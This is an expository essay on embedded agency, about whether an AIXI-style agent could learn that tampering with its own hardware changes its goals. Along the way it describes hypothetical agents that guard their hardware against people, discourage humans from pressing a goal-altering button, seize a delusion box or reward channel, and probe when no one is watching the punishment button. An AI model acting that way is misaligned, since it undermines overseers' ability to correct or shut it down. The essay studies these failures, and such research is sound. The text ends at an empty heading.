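# How an Agent Could Learn That Changing Its Own Brain Changes Its Goals

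## The agent, its goal function and the claim it has to learn

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings and uses the information it gets back to choose its next action. Every agent built so far runs on a physical machine, and some part of that machine, such as a line of code that adds up points or a stored target, determines what the agent pursues. That part is the agent's goal function, and changing it changes what the agent will pursue from then on. Engineers know this about the machines they build, but the agent may not know it about itself, even if it knows a great deal of physics.

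A simple imaginary agent wants there to be as many Grues as possible at the end of its run. A Grue is an arbitrary object. At each time step the agent outputs either 1, which makes an apparatus in the room create a Grue, or 0, which makes the apparatus destroy one. The agent then receives a count of the Grues, the time, and a camera picture of the room. The room contains a grey cabinet with a button on it. The cabinet is in fact the computer that runs the agent, and pressing the button reverses the agent's goal function, so that it wants as few Grues as possible and outputs 0 where it would have output 1.

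Suppose that 500 Grues exist and 100 steps remain. The run ends with 600 Grues if nobody presses the button, and with 400 if somebody presses it now. Pressing the button therefore makes a difference of 200 Grues to the agent, but the agent can work that out only if it has the right beliefs about the cabinet.

### How the agent learns

What the agent receives at one time step is a percept: an observation and, in some designs, a numerical reward. Actions and percepts alternate, and together they form the agent's history. The agent's world model is a set of hypotheses about how percepts depend on actions, each with a probability, and the agent revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

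$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *P(h)* is the prior, the probability of hypothesis *h* before the new evidence *e*. *P(e | h)* is the probability of *e* if *h* is true, and *P(e)* is the average of *P(e | h)* over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

The Grue agent might start with two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. Under A, an output of 1 always makes a Grue. Under B, the number of Grues goes up or down with equal probability, whatever the agent outputs. The agent outputs 1 and the number goes up. This result has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so *P(e)* is 3/4 and the probability of A rises to (1 × 1/2) ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. A second success raises it to 4/5, and ten in a row raise it to 1024/1025.

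Two limits of the arithmetic matter a lot for the button. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every percept, no sequence of percepts will change their relative probabilities.

The agent's own actions usually don't affect this calculation. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the example of an agent that acts three times and observes 1, 0, 1. A hypothesis that yields 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives that history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The three actions don't change the result because Hibbard assumes the agent is deterministic and gives each action probability 1. An outsider who watched the Grue agent switch from 1s to 0s would take the switch as evidence that something had happened to it, but an agent using Hibbard's calculation gives its own switch probability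 1 and so doesn't count it as evidence.

### AIXI

Much of the debate about what an agent can learn about itself concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI takes every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

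$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each *q* is a candidate world, a program that takes in the agent's actions *a* and prints observations *o* and rewards *r*. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. The inner sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has received so far. A program that gets one observation or reward wrong is excluded permanently, which is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and 0. Noisy worlds are represented as mixtures of deterministic programs. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *k*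 to the last step *m*. The alternating sums and maximisations average over what AIXI might receive and choose the best response to it at each step until the end of its life.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter calls it a theory or definition more than an algorithm. He also reports that a scaled-down approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI is useful here because its definition is complete, so one can look at the formula and ask what such an agent could come to believe about a grey cabinet.

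AIXI's actions enter the formula only as inputs to the candidate worlds, so no *q* has to produce them. When AIXI works out what it will do fifty steps from now, the later maximisations fill in whichever action would then bring the most reward, as though nothing could change how AIXI chooses in the meantime. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, which takes its own policy to be fixed and safe from anything in the environment. They compare it to a person playing a video game. A Cartesian agent is one whose hypotheses place its own reasoning outside the world and connect the two only by inputs and outputs. How much such an agent could still learn about its hardware indirectly is disputed.

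### Goals about percepts and goals about the world

AIXI's goal function ranks outcomes by total reward, which is part of the percept. One could build a Grue-counting AIXI by wiring the counter to the reward input, or one could do away with reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI to utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of actions and percepts, and prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of them (the continuous ones). Utility functions allow many more goals than total reward does, but they still rank only what the agent did and received. A history in which the camera showed a thousand Grues scores the same whether or not any Grues existed.

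Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring illustrated the difference with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In Hibbard's retelling of their argument, *P* is the agent's probability that such a box exists, and *r* is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can earn without using the box if it exists. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The box is therefore the better choice once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds for *r* = 0.5, and an agent that explores can become arbitrarily confident that the box exists. The original arguments are not complete proofs, as Hibbard notes, but their conclusion is hard to avoid for an agent that cares only about its inputs.

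His own remedy is to define the goal function in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history, and then computes utility from the states of that model. His example is his dogs: he cannot see or hear them, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he counts them as reasonably happy on the strength of his model and not of anything in view. In symbols, where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states and *q₀* is the model the agent has settled on:

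$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z \mid h, q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

If the Grue agent has locked five Grues in a shed and thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief has taken them all, it values the contents of the shed at 4.5 Grues, even if none are on camera. The drawback is that the designer has to describe a Grue before the agent has a world model, and if nothing in the later model matches that description, the agent has nothing to pursue. Hibbard supports the proposal with worked examples but does not prove that it prevents self-delusion in general.

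The Grue agent has a goal function on world states, so it cares about Grues themselves and would not be satisfied with a doctored counter. But such an agent can guard real Grues against thieves and faulty sensors and still ignore the button that would turn it into a destroyer of Grues, because it does not see how the button would affect its own later behaviour.

For a reward-driven agent such as AIXI, the equivalent of the button would be a change that made it minimise reward. If a programmer starts rewarding AIXI for destroying Grues, AIXI will destroy them, but its goal function stays the same because it still maximises reward.

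### Three beliefs

What the agent needs to believe about the cabinet comes in three parts:

1. This machine computes my actions.
2. This part of the machine fixes which outcomes I pursue.
3. Changing that part would change what I pursue later.

A Grue agent that believes none of these claims regards the cabinet as an ordinary object, even though it knows the cabinet's mass, temperature and circuit layout. It predicts 600 Grues whether somebody presses the button or takes a sledgehammer to the cabinet. It might even drop an anvil on the cabinet out of curiosity, which AIXI's critics call the anvil problem.

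Once the agent has the first belief, it expects a smashed cabinet to compute nothing, so its forecast for the sledgehammer falls to 500 and it has a reason to keep hammers away. Its forecast for the button may not change. For example, the cabinet might hold forty circuit boards, and the agent might think the one behind the button controls the fan. It would then know where its choices come from but not which component makes them Grue-friendly.

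Then it studies the wiring diagram and finds a memory cell that holds the number +1. Before the program compares two plans, it multiplies the Grue count of each by that number. The agent correctly concludes that this cell is why it prefers more Grues to fewer, and now has the second belief. It can still lack the third, because it may think that the program read the cell only once, at start-up, and that a later press would do nothing. That would be true on some machines, so the third belief depends on a further fact about the hardware and does not follow from the second.

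The other way to lack it, which is odder and probably more important, is to know what the cell does but never use that knowledge when planning. To forecast its action at step 50, the agent works out which action would be best then by its present standard, and gets 1 whether or not the scenario includes a press at step 10. In effect, it predicts its future choices by making them now. AIXI's nested maximisations have this form. Only an agent that uses the altered cell to forecast its later actions arrives at 400 Grues.

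### Why the agent has to learn this at all

Designers can leave all of this out, and commonly do. Single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with fixed channels for actions and observations (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible thing outside it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same materials. Alexei's outlook is harmless for a chess program, since no move on the board can affect the processor. It becomes a mistake when anyone, including the agent, can access the hardware the agent runs on.

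The designer might be able to write the belief in, but a belief that the agent can revise in light of evidence would be more useful. A written-in belief such as "you are the grey cabinet" has to match an object in a world model that the agent has yet to learn, which is the difficulty Hibbard met with goals. It would also become false if someone moved the program to a new machine.

Better physics will not supply it either. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that even a perfect theory of the universe predicts nothing for an observer who does not know where in the universe he is. His extreme example is the string made by writing out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). It contains every finite sequence, including a full description of our universe, but it is useless without the position at which to look. He therefore scores a theory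 by the combined length of two programs, one that generates the universe and one that picks out a particular observer's observations from it. The second program can be short. By his estimate, it takes about 75 bits to single out our sun among all the stars there have been, 3 bits for the earth among eight planets, and 33 bits for one person among 7 billion. But the laws of physics do not supply these bits, and the bits locate only a point of view, so an agent could know exactly where its camera is and have no idea which object computes its actions.

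Philosophers study this sort of ignorance in their work on self-locating beliefs, which concern one's own place in the world rather than what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's account of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he realised that he was that shopper. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Some philosophers deny that such beliefs form a special category. Even if they are right, the Grue agent still has the same difficulty, because a blueprint of the room that doesn't mark which object is "me" leaves the agent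 in the gods' position.

An agent in a hall with eight identical cabinets, each with a light that shows the cabinet's latest output, needs three bits of information to find its own cabinet. It can get them by outputting ten random digits and looking for the cabinet whose light showed the same ten. If the other seven cabinets also produce random digits, the chance that any of them matches by accident is under 1%. A match is therefore good evidence about which cabinet goes with the agent's outputs, but much weaker evidence that the cabinet computes them, because a relay passing on choices made elsewhere would have shown the same digits.

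## Whether the agent's hypotheses can include the claim

Ten matching digits count as evidence only if the agent has a hypothesis they can support. If its hypothesis class contains no world in which a machine computes its choices, the agent gives that possibility zero probability and will always do so, however long the light on the grey cabinet flashes in step with its outputs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AIXI is in roughly this position. Rob Bensinger, writing as Rob B in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

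### An agent outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and no computer program can do what AIXI does, so none of its hypotheses can exactly describe a world with AIXI running inside it. So, the argument goes, nothing AIXI observes could persuade it that it exists as a machine.

Writing Hutter's formula differently would not remove the mismatch. Suppose somebody writes a program that predicts sequences of 0s and 1s as well as the predictive half of AIXI, which researchers call Solomonoff induction. Somebody else could then write a spoiler, a program that runs the predictor and prints whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. Say the spoiler is 300 bits long. Because Solomonoff induction weights every program by its length, the predictor must assign the spoiler's sequence a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰⁰, however long the sequence grows. But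 the predictor assigns each bit the spoiler prints a probability of at most 1/2, so after 301 bits the probability of the whole sequence is at most 2⁻³⁰¹. This is a contradiction, so nobody can write such a predictor.

Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't bring the predictor into its own hypothesis class. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that if the hypotheses get an ordinary, deterministic oracle, the best predictor over the enlarged class needs a stronger one. If the hypotheses then get the stronger oracle, the class grows again and the predictor is still outside it.

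Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. A computer could run AIXItl in principle, but running all those programs takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle. If *l* is 1,000, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ times the limit AIXItl sets for its hypotheses, so it is not in its own hypothesis class either.

It is less clear how much follows from this. Xia rightly points out that mathematicians reason about uncomputable objects all the time, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as big as one. The Grue agent needs only a rough model of the cabinet, not a perfect simulation, to predict that pressing the button will lead to a run of 0s.

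AIXI's prediction errors are also bounded, whether or not the true world is in its class. Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI does worse than any program in the class by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that program's starting weight. For example, its total loss over its whole life is at most 1,000 bits more than that of a 1,000-bit program. Xia therefore suggests that AIXI would end up relying on some program that reasons about machines the way Bensinger does. Bensinger replies that such a program would have to predict percepts better than its rivals, and that simpler rivals can match its record so far and differ only about what happens after the tampering. Demski and Garrabrant add that when the true world is missing from the class, the agent may estimate hidden variables badly and fail to identify causal structure. Which object computes the agent's actions is a question about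 causal structure.

A more serious obstacle, which better approximations would not remove, is that AIXI's formula treats actions as inputs to the programs that might describe its world. Suppose a Grue-counting AIXI considers two programs for the room. In the obedient program, the apparatus obeys whatever action AIXI feeds in. The self-sufficient program simulates the cabinet's circuits, works out the cabinet's output itself, and has the apparatus obey that. It doesn't use AIXI's input, so it yields the same number of Grues whether AIXI enters a 1 or a 0. Under the obedient program, output 1 yields two more Grues than output 0. Even if AIXI gave the self-sufficient program a probability of 99%, output 1 would have an expected advantage of 0.02 Grues, so AIXI would pick 1, as it would if the self-sufficient program didn't exist.

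In practice the self-sufficient program would never get near 99%, because simulating the circuits takes extra bits and AIXI gives programs no credit for predicting its actions. The most likely program is probably a model of the room, plus code that reads out the camera's signal and code that writes AIXI's actions in at the output wire. An AIXI that relied on this program would have reason to guard the camera and the wire. It would regard the circuit boards between them as idle hardware and might remove them to save electricity.

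### The anvil problem

Bensinger and Yudkowsky illustrate this with an anvil. AIXI controls a robot body, has learned a lot of physics, and considers what would happen if it dropped an anvil on its own head. It correctly predicts that the casing will crumple. But it also has to predict its next percepts, and all its ordinary hypotheses predict that there will be some. If AIXI has spent its life in a laboratory, Bensinger suggests, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is out of the way. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once it is free of its clumsy body.

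The obvious repair is for the programmers to train AIXI by lowering its reward a little whenever it picks up an anvil. Xia argues that an agent so good at finding patterns would soon generalise to other dangers. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would ignore any danger it expected them to miss. It would also notice that punishment comes only when a hand is near the punishment button, and would have reason to test what happens when nobody is there. Finally, some jobs don't allow a wide safety margin, such as rescuing mountaineers, where a robot has to work at the edge of cliffs.

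Xia then proposes to put death into the hypothesis class by adding programs that halt. If the program that produces AIXI's percepts stops running, the percepts stop too, which seems a fair model of being crushed. The difficulty is the weight such a program gets. Suppose the simplest program that fits everything AIXI has seen is *n* bits long and keeps running after the anvil falls. A rival that prints the same history and then halts at the impact needs an extra instruction, which takes, say, 10 bits. Both programs give the history so far a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule gives

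$$\frac{P(\text{halts} \mid \text{history})}{P(\text{continues} \mid \text{history})}=\frac{1\times 2^{-(n+10)}}{1\times 2^{-n}}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

More data of the same kind makes no difference, because the two programs make the same predictions about it. Their predictions differ only about what follows the impact, when AIXI no longer exists to update. Having the program print a special DEATH symbol forever after the impact runs into the same problem, because the symbol also takes bits to describe and AIXI has never seen one.

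Xia objects that some sequences suggest their own end. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros for ever. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that a life looks like that, because AIXI's history up to the cliff edge has many ups and downs, and every bad stretch has ended. He compares AIXI to a person who has burned and cut himself all morning while trying to make toast, but still doesn't conclude that another attempt will end the universe.

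AIXI's class already includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For agents that maximise value, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero for ever. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

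For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 1/10 at each step. If it is still alive after 50 steps, the deadly world has a likelihood of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the agent is more than 99% sure that it lives in the safe one. It would be just as sure if it lived in the deadly world and had survived by luck. But the same paper shows by example that AIXI can keep a high estimate of death for actions it has never taken. So Bensinger overstates the case if he means that AIXI can never strongly expect an untried anvil to kill it. Whether it does depends on the weights it started with, and it learns nothing about the anvil from its own survival.

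The button on the cabinet is different because the agent survives when somebody presses it. The camera keeps sending pictures afterwards, and the counter goes from 500 to 499 to 498. The agent can therefore check the predictions of a hypothesis about the button. If that hypothesis starts at 1/1024 of its rival's weight, ten observations that each favour it by a factor of two will make the weights equal.

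Partial damage has the same advantage over death. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and pools their data. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, the agent can no longer observe or act in that place. After a few such losses, it could reasonably infer what would happen if it lost the last one.

### Tampering as just another environment

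Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on drafts of Bensinger's argument, and one of them rejected most of it. This researcher imagined AIXI running on some fantastic chip in a robot and receiving its rewards by radio. The researcher argued that death needs no special treatment because it is equivalent to an endless black picture with a fixed, low reward, and AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable version of that. The researcher also argued that people avoid anvils without fully understanding their own workings, so AIXI doesn't need to fully understand its own either.

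The specialist answers that AIXI can learn the effects of tampering if they are computable. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, choosing to stretch out the left arm stretches out the right arm instead. A program can describe an environment that changes in this way at step 718, and that program was in AIXI's hypothesis class from the start. AIXI believes that it chose the left arm, sees the right arm move, and updates. The same holds for any computable scrambling of actions or observations. If the scrambling is uncomputable, no computable agent could learn it either.

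This works well for action corruption, a difference between the action an agent's decision rule selects and the action its body carries out. Suppose somebody swaps two wires in the Grue room, so that a 1 destroys a Grue and a 0 makes one. AIXI outputs 1 and sees the count fall from 500 to 499. If that is enough for it to work out what has happened, it outputs 0 for the remaining 99 steps and finishes with 598 Grues, two fewer than it would have had without the swap.

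The class can also include the button's effect, at least indirectly. The specialist recommends thinking of AIXI as choosing a policy at the start and then following it. On that view, when an agent's goal function changes halfway, its environment starts overriding its actions. In the Grue room, a simple program could have the apparatus destroy one Grue per step after a press, whatever AIXI puts in. A more general program could simulate the cabinet, pass AIXI's actions on to the apparatus while the simulated cabinet is intact, and use the simulated cabinet's own output once somebody has tampered with it. Under either program, AIXI correctly forecasts 400 Grues for a press, even though neither program represents the cabinet as computing AIXI's actions before the press.

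The specialist is therefore right that the class is much richer than the slogan about uncomputability suggests. But the disguised hypothesis has the same weakness as the halting program. If the override takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of a program in which the button does nothing, and nothing that happens before the first press can raise that fraction. AIXI's expected loss from a press is then 0.0002 Grues, so it would press the button for any small advantage, or to see what happens. In a complicated world, the programs can also only approximate what a goal-reversed AIXI would do, because it is as uncomputable as AIXI itself.

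The comparison with the swapped wires also fails after the button is pressed. When the wires are swapped, AIXI still wants Grues, notices that its choices have the wrong effect, and compensates. The button changes the choices themselves, so no Grue-loving agent is left to compensate. Percepts still arrive, but the agent receiving them outputs 0 on purpose and sees the count fall as expected.

Hutter apparently expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader who had discussed it with him reported his view that an agent would learn a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hand when they write. The reader added that the model would cover all of the agent's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. That gap may be tolerable to somebody worried about hammers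 and cliffs, but the button alters that part of the cabinet.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposes giving the agent bridge hypotheses, which are revisable hypotheses about which physical states correspond to its own experiences and computations. AIXI in effect has a single bridge hypothesis that it can never revise, which is that its sensory input is whatever the true program prints. Bensinger's agent would look for a simple, law-governed universe paired with a simple bridge into it. For the Grue agent, one such pair is ordinary physics and the statement "my outputs are the voltages on pin 7 of the grey cabinet's processor".

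This changes which hypothesis about the anvil gets more weight. Physics that covers crushed tin cans also covers crushed cabinets, and a crushed processor has no voltage on pin 7. The end of the agent's outputs therefore follows from things it already believes and takes no extra bits to specify. The hypothesis that the agent goes on acting after the impact needs an additional clause, so it gets a lower weight. An agent of this kind could predict its own death without having observed any other.

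For the button, the bridge has to cover more of the machine. A bridge to pin 7 identifies only where the agent's outputs come from. To forecast 400 Grues, the agent also needs something like "the cell that holds +1 makes me rank more Grues above fewer", and it has to predict its later outputs by running its physics forward from the altered cell.

Nobody in the dialogue offers a formula for the proposal. Xia complains that its vagueness might hide worse flaws than AIXI's, and Bensinger calls the worry completely reasonable. Bensinger is optimistic mainly because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, so some better way of reasoning must exist. That is weak support for bridge hypotheses in particular, since evolution and watchful parents explain a good deal of human caution. Demski and Garrabrant are also unsure that the structure is right. An agent would have to keep separate accounts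 of what it knows by introspection, what the universe is like, and how the two connect, which is not how they imagine babies learning. They add that any bridge would have to connect two different types of thing, "mental stuff" and "physics stuff".

### Goal functions on the world model

Another repair changes what the agent cares about instead of changing its hypotheses. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue argued that if the goal function applies to the world model, the agent can find itself in the model and the problem of self-modelling disappears. The commenter cited Hibbard's two-step definition of utility. Another commenter mentioned Alex Mennen's version of AIXI, whose utility depends on the environment rather than on a reward signal.

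The change does let the agent's goals cover what happens after its death. A goal function over percepts can't rank outcomes that come after the percepts stop, but the Grue agent can value a room where its cabinet lies in pieces and 500 Grues stand on the floor. A goal about the world also removes one motive for seizing control of a reward channel.

But the repair works only if the agent also has the right belief about which object in its model makes its choices, and the goal function doesn't supply that belief. The Grue agent has had this kind of goal function all along, so without that belief it can still ignore the button. Another commenter said they had no idea how to start writing a program that could find a copy of itself in its model of the universe, let alone one that could sensibly value the state of an arbitrary Turing machine.

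### Reflective oracles

The remaining repair addresses the original complaint that an agent like AIXI is too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses. Researchers already knew of small classes of hypotheses that avoid the problem. One example comes from a repeated game in which two players either cooperate or defect. Suppose an agent considers only opponents who cooperate until some step, or until the other player defects, and then defect for good. Its best response is always a strategy of the same kind, so the class contains the agents that reason with it. If the class also includes the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a very large class that does contain the agents that reason with it.

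They use a reflective oracle. One asks it about a machine *T*, an input *x* and a number *p*: does *T* print 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*? The machine may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. Writing λ for the machine's output probabilities and *O* for the oracle's answer, the oracle has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1 \qquad\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

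The spoiler shows how this avoids contradiction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always prints 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither condition applies and the random answer is allowed.

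Leike and colleagues prove that a predictor that mixes all the machines with access to such an oracle is itself one of those machines. A machine with that access can also compute the best policy for the predictor. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.9 from output 1 and 0.7 from output 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.9 − 0.7 + 1)/2, or 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The oracle must answer yes, so the agent outputs 1. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2, and choosing by coin flip would do no harm. A reflective oracle is weaker than one that solves the halting problem. An ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle, although one can't tell how long that will take.

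Kusum also considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and nothing computable generates the odd bits. Plain Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the rule for the even bits, but a normalised version and the predictor with a reflective oracle both learn it. This result concerns passive prediction, not action, but it suggests that an agent could learn one regularity about a cabinet without being able to model everything else in the room.

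With a reflective oracle, the agent can give a positive probability to the hypothesis "the grey cabinet runs exactly my algorithm", which AIXI could never do. That answers the argument from uncomputability, but it doesn't make the agent believe that the cabinet computes the agent's actions. In the construction by Leike and colleagues, hypotheses about the environment still take the agent's actions as input and don't have to predict them. The agent can therefore suppose that the room contains a perfect twin and still treat its own actions as coming from outside the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions, so that an agent's own policy is among those it considers.

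An agent may not learn the truth even if its hypothesis class includes it. Leike and colleagues describe two players who each show one side of a penny. The first wins when the sides match, and the second wins when they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, and both players' hypothesis classes include the truth about the game. But each began almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else. Agents of this kind generally don't learn what would follow from actions they never take. An agent that occasionally picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while does explore enough to learn, but in the Grue room that could mean pressing the button.

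Demski and Garrabrant point out that, like AIXI, agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The computer in the grey cabinet has limited computing power. It might have a correct wiring diagram, and physics that implies 400 Grues after a press, but not yet have worked that out when somebody reaches for the button.

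## Why a change of goal can leave no trace in the agent's records

An AIXI-type agent can sometimes learn to protect its hardware without believing that the hardware is its own. According to the forum post *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, this works when the agent can translate harm to itself into harm to the universe. Whether it can depends on what the tampering leaves in its records. Suppose an engineer keeps rewiring the button on the grey cabinet, and after each rewiring, a press does something different. At first it cuts the agent's power, then it erases its memory, then it alters its memory, and finally it reverses its goal again. The agent has already run long enough to know that a 1 makes a Grue and a 0 destroys one.

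### Power cuts and damaged memories

In the first version, a press switches the cabinet off for one time step. The agent experiences nothing during the gap and receives clock readings of 40 and then 42, so as far as it can tell the universe has jumped forward. It can hypothesize that the button makes the universe skip a step, which is false but fits the records and is good enough for planning. If a press switches the cabinet off for twenty steps, the run ends with 580 Grues instead of 600, and thieves may take some of those while the agent is off. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent presses. If power surges and knocks have also made the clock jump, it may start to guard the power supply and the casing as well. A goal function that counted Grues only at the steps the agent observes might give it no reason to avoid the jumps.

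In the second version, a press wipes the agent's memory. Ten successes had raised its confidence that 1 makes a Grue to 1024/1025. After the wipe, its confidence returns to 1/2, and it learns the apparatus from scratch with no sign that it had learned it before. The wipe removes the experience that could teach the agent that wipes are bad, so it won't guard against them. It might still come to avoid the button if the wipe sometimes failed and left garbled records behind. If a press removed only the last ten steps, the record of the press would be gone too, but the clock would seem to jump, so the press would look like a power cut.

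Theories like AIXI usually give the agent a perfect memory of its whole history. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. In the third version of the button, a press does this by changing a single stored number. Suppose the agent output 1 six times in a row and received the counts 501 to 506, and the press changes the fourth count from 504 to 503. The records now read 501, 502, 503, 503, 505, 506. According to these records, outputting 1 made no Grues at the fourth step and two at the fifth, which the agent has never known to happen. The camera picture from the fourth step may also show 504 Grues still.

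If a forger changed the picture and all the other evidence, the agent would have a consistent false history and would believe it. If the forgery were clumsy, the agent would notice that something was wrong, but because it takes its own memory as accurate, it would conclude that the world behaved oddly at step 4.

The agent also can't attribute an odd moment directly to the button. If the press came at step 14, it came ten steps after the event it seemed to change, and AIXI's programs produce percepts in order, so a later press can't alter an earlier percept in any of them. The agent might still find that odd moments tend to occur when people are already planning to press the button. It would then try to stop people from forming such plans, or encourage the plans if the changes seemed to add Grues. The pattern would be harder to find with a gap of ninety steps, since people rarely plan to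 press a button that far ahead.

### The reversed goal

In the final version, the button again reverses the agent's goal. The agent outputs 1 nine times, and the count rises from 500 to 509. Somebody then presses the button, and the agent outputs 0 three times, and the count falls to 506. The clock hasn't jumped and the memory is intact. Every 1 in the records comes with a rise and every 0 with a fall, as the agent already knew. The records would be the same if the press had left the goal function alone and made the program choose its worst-ranked action instead of its best.

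The formula by which AIXI updates its beliefs shows that this is not a lack of data. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), write it as

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}$$

Here *ν* is a possible environment, *w* is its weight, *h* is the history before step *t*, *a* is the agent's action at that step, and *e* is the percept that follows. This is Bayes' rule again, with *ξ*, the average prediction of all the environments, in place of *P(e)*. The action appears only to the right of the bar, as a given, and no factor in the formula gives the probability that the agent would take it.

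Now compare two hypotheses. *N* is "the button does nothing", and *R* is "the button reverses my choices". Both include the same apparatus, which makes a Grue for a 1 and destroys one for a 0. They differ only about which outputs the agent will produce after a press. Dividing one update by the other removes the denominators:

$$\frac{P(R\mid h)}{P(N\mid h)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(N)}\times\prod_{t}\frac{P(e_t\mid R,\,h_{<t},\,a_t)}{P(e_t\mid N,\,h_{<t},\,a_t)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(N)}$$

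When the agent has output a 0 after a press, *R* and *N* both assign probability 1 to a fall in the count. Each factor in the product is therefore 1, and the product is still 1 after a thousand presses. If *R* started with a millionth of the weight of *N*, the ratio stays at a millionth.

A higher prior for *R* wouldn't help either. *R* and *N* agree on every percept given the actions, and AIXI assumes in any case that it will choose the best action at each later step. Even if AIXI gave *R* a probability of 99%, it would still forecast 600 Grues after a press.

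Sensors inside the cabinet don't change this. Bensinger, writing as Rob B in a dialogue, argues that a Cartesian agent with detailed and accurate models of its hardware still won't recognise that large changes to its software are possible. Suppose a sensor reads the memory cell that holds +1. The agent will learn that a press turns the reading to −1, and may predict the reading perfectly. But it will still treat its outputs as given, so it will learn nothing from the reading about what it will choose.

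### Whether the agent would notice anyway

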